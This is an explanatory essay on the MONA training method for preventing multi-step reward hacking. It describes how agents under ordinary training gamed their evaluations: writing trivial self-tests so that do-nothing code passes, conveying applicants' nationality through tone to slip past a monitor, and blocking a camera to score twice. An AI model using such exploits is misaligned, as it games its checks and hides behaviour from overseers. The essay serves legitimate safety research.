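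*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training is myopic because it adjusts each action only according to its own reward, but the overseer who approves the actions looks ahead, scoring each one by how useful they expect it to be later. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment, so in a conversation a step is a turn. An exploit counts as multi-step if at least two of its steps were needed for the high return and neither would have been enough alone.

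### Why setting up an exploit stops paying

At turn *k*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r_k + γ·r_(k+1) + γ²·r_(k+2) + …

while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r_k + approval_k

MONA's objective leaves out later rewards, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0, and adds the overseer's approval to each turn's reward. In practice, the trainer collects whole rollouts, splits them into single-turn episodes and runs the usual update. MTDrive's driving model also learned from each turn's own score. MONA differs mainly in its strict rules about where that score may come from.

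Suppose an airline agent earns a reward of 1 at the end of the conversation if the customer believes their flight has been changed. The change works 70% of the time. When it fails, the customer gets an email, so a false claim of success earns 0. The agent can switch off the customer's email notifications, but only at its first turn. If it does, it can claim success every time. The overseer gives 0.2 for looking up the booking and 0.1 for switching off notifications, which looks pointless but harmless. With γ = 1, the two methods score the first turn as follows.

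| First action | Approval | Expected later reward | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the booking | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Switch off notifications | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the exploit, whereas MONA favours the lookup if the overseer judges the exploit's first move less useful than an honest alternative. The overseer can make that judgement without understanding the exploit.

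Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a diagram in which arrows run from each action to the states and rewards it affects. In ordinary training, arrows lead from the agent's first action through every later state to a reward it is trained to maximize, so the agent can gain by influencing any of those states. Under MONA, the agent can gain only by influencing the current turn's state, reward and approval.

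MONA still allows exploits within a single turn. If the customer's notifications are already off, a false claim at the last turn earns a reward of 1 under MONA too. The agent can also gain by making an action look more useful to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns approval immediately.

They argue that single-turn exploits are easier to catch, because one turn gives an agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation and less chance to reach a situation that nobody understands. This argument depends on how much an agent can do in one turn. An agent that writes and runs a long program in a single turn could set up the exploit and collect the reward before anyone scores the turn.

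### Three experiments

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-turn tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores in these tasks, so they differed only in whether the second turn's reward counted towards the first.

In the programming task, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small length penalty. The test rating had a tenth of the weight of the code's score.

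After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good held-out tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-out tests. The paper plots ten runs of each method but doesn't give final scores in the text.

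The loan task had a different exploit. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

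With ordinary training, the agent exceeded that limit, although its average monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, one summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with identical finances, the agent stressed how little income was left. When the researchers swapped the nationality in the applications and changed nothing else, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score.

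The monitor probably did not cause the agent to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still conveyed it only through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject. They also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and found that the exploit began in a single turn, as a slanted summary that would sway any reader. The two turns came to depend on each other only later in training.

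The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can block the camera with a box and then push in two. Approval here was calculated from how well a policy that plays as intended would do from each position.

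The paper again reports this result mainly as curves. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final numbers from data DeepMind released, without repeating the training.

| Training with PPO | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many future steps counted in the game. With accurate approval, looking one step ahead was enough to play as intended, and the exploit became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could look further ahead before it began to cheat. A developer who doesn't know which exploits exist can't calculate a safe horizon this way.

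### Does the agent avoid the exploit or just fail to find it?

Filan (2025), who interviewed the paper's co-author David Lindner for the podcast AXRP, raised the problem that in the programming task, a trivial test can be perfectly correct. If the rater gives it full marks, MONA does not favor a thorough test over it, and the result depends on what the model already tends to write. In the airline example, this would be like giving both first actions 0.2.

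Lindner replied that the rater probably somewhat favoured thorough tests, even though its instructions covered only validity and correctness. He considers this realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But the researchers never tried a rater that scored correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how MONA behaves when the overseer is indifferent to thoroughness. It does show that ordinary training created an incentive to cheat, since both methods used the same rater.

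In another test on the grid, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera. After training with MONA, it played as intended. Because the agent already used the exploit, failure to discover it can't explain the result. But approval in this test favoured the intended play, so the test doesn't show what happens when both behaviours receive equal approval.

MONA also gives no guarantee about an agent's goals. In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that an agent might acquire long-term goals for other reasons and choose an action now that commits it to a harmful plan. Training would not reward the agent for the plan's later success, but it might not remove the plan either.

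### Approval based on outcomes brings the exploit back

The safeguard depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task by changing how the first turn was rated. An untrained copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. Training was still myopic, but the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because slanted summaries led the copy to better-scoring decisions and so earned more reward within the first turn.

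In the airline example too, if the trainer simulated the rest of the conversation and used the final score as approval, switching off notifications would earn 1.0 and looking up the booking 0.7. MONA would then favour the exploit, as ordinary training does.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | What it can let through |
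|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Little, but it also rules out plans they couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Actions that mislead the overseer at that turn |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Exploits the predictor foresees but the overseer doesn't |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Exploits the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
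| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any exploit that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Everything that ordinary training lets through |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and the first-turn ratings in their two language-model tasks were of this kind. Better forecasting can make the approval less safe. In a prediction market, for example, traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

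Filan raised the same point about human overseers, drawing on a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. An overseer who doesn't foresee the good result has no reason to approve the first step, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. The danger is an overseer who can tell that an action will lead to a good-looking result but not that the result depends on cheating. In Filan's example, an agent sets up a company, and the overseer can predict that it will make money but not how. Lindner agreed that MONA would fail in such a case, but he thought it less likely than either of the other two cases. The experiments can't show how common such cases are.

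Even if approval can't depend on a task's final outcome, the overseer can still see the immediate result of each action. In the discussion under the blog post, one of the researchers recommended this for agents operating a computer. The overseer could then see that a click had opened the wrong page, but not whether the whole task succeeded.

Heath tried a simpler overseer for Camera Dropbox. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action belonged to intended play and another to predict whether it belonged to the exploit, then used the difference between their predictions as approval. In his best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time.

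This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He also ran most settings only once. His second classifier needed examples labelled as cheating, so someone had to recognise the exploit first, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can.

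### Good plans that nobody foresees

An overseer who can't see why a harmful plan would work may also miss why a good one would. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn a move like move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this was too pessimistic, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He said some opening moves that Go programs have discovered are better examples, since a person may need to play about ten moves ahead to see their value. He suggested training a Go program on approval based on a strong amateur's estimates of each position, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. This would directly measure how much performance MONA gives up. The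 three environments can't be used to measure that, because the highest measured reward in each came from cheating.

In theory, an agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action is the return an expert would expect if they took over after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which maximises MONA's objective then gets at least as much return as the expert from every state, because it picks the best next action at each turn instead of copying the expert's. Lindner makes a similar argument from experience. He can often recognise a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

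According to a second theorem, MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the expected return under that policy. But when the reward has a loophole, that policy may be the exploit. If the approval forecast the reward perfectly, MONA would therefore lose no performance but would also give no protection against the exploit.

Approval also takes a lot of human effort if people have to think through the consequences of every action. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA, since developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They proposed it for much more capable systems, and for special cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

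### The training horizon and the judge's view

Per-turn approval can both cause bad habits and protect against them, because "short-sighted" can describe either the training or the judge. The blog post distinguishes between foresight that comes from the reward and foresight that comes from the optimisation, and the table shows the two separately.

| Training counts | Judge goes by the immediate impression | Judge considers the expected consequences |
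|---|---|---|
| This turn only | Next-turn preference training | MONA and look-ahead rewards |
| The whole episode | Ordinary multi-turn training on scores for what has happened so far | Ordinary multi-turn training on far-sighted turn scores |

Next-turn preference training is short-sighted in both ways. When a customer asks to move "my flight" without saying which one, it favours a guess over a question, and later outcomes cannot correct this. An overseer who expected the question to lead to the right list of flights would score it above the guess, so an agent trained with MONA would learn to ask. Ordinary multi-turn training would also teach the agent to ask, by passing the reward for the final answer back to the question, but it would pass back the reward for switching off notifications in the same way.

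The two kinds of judge differ by degree. Lindner describes ordinary training on human preferences as already close to MONA, because it usually optimises one reply at a time. A rater who considers how the user will respond supplies some of the foresight that MONA needs.

Flattery is harder to fix with either change. Training on the whole conversation would still reward praise for a weak poem if the user enjoyed it, and MONA would help only if the overseer recognised that the praise was unhelpful. MONA should work better against the risky advice that Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to give, because users' later ratings would not count towards the reward for that advice. However, an overseer who liked the advice itself could still reward it.

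MONA and look-ahead rewards share a place in the table because both credit a turn for its expected consequences. In MONA, the overseer has to see why the action would help. A look-ahead reward like CollabLLM's depends on how a simulated conversation turns out, so a reply can earn a high reward even if nobody understands why it worked. CollabLLM is next to last in the list of approval sources because the assistant itself continues that conversation. Its window limits the risk, since with a window of two turns, an exploit whose benefit comes five turns later earns no extra reward.

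Simulated outcomes can expose a one-turn exploit better than an overseer's prediction can. Liang and colleagues propose reducing sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what happens after a reply. A rater who saw the customer arrive at the airport without a ticket would no longer reward the false booking claim. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but would rather keep outcomes out of the approval and help people judge single replies in other ways. Their loan experiment supports the concern about multi-turn exploits, but none of their environments includes a user whom the agent could flatter or deceive, so they have not compared the two approaches on that problem.
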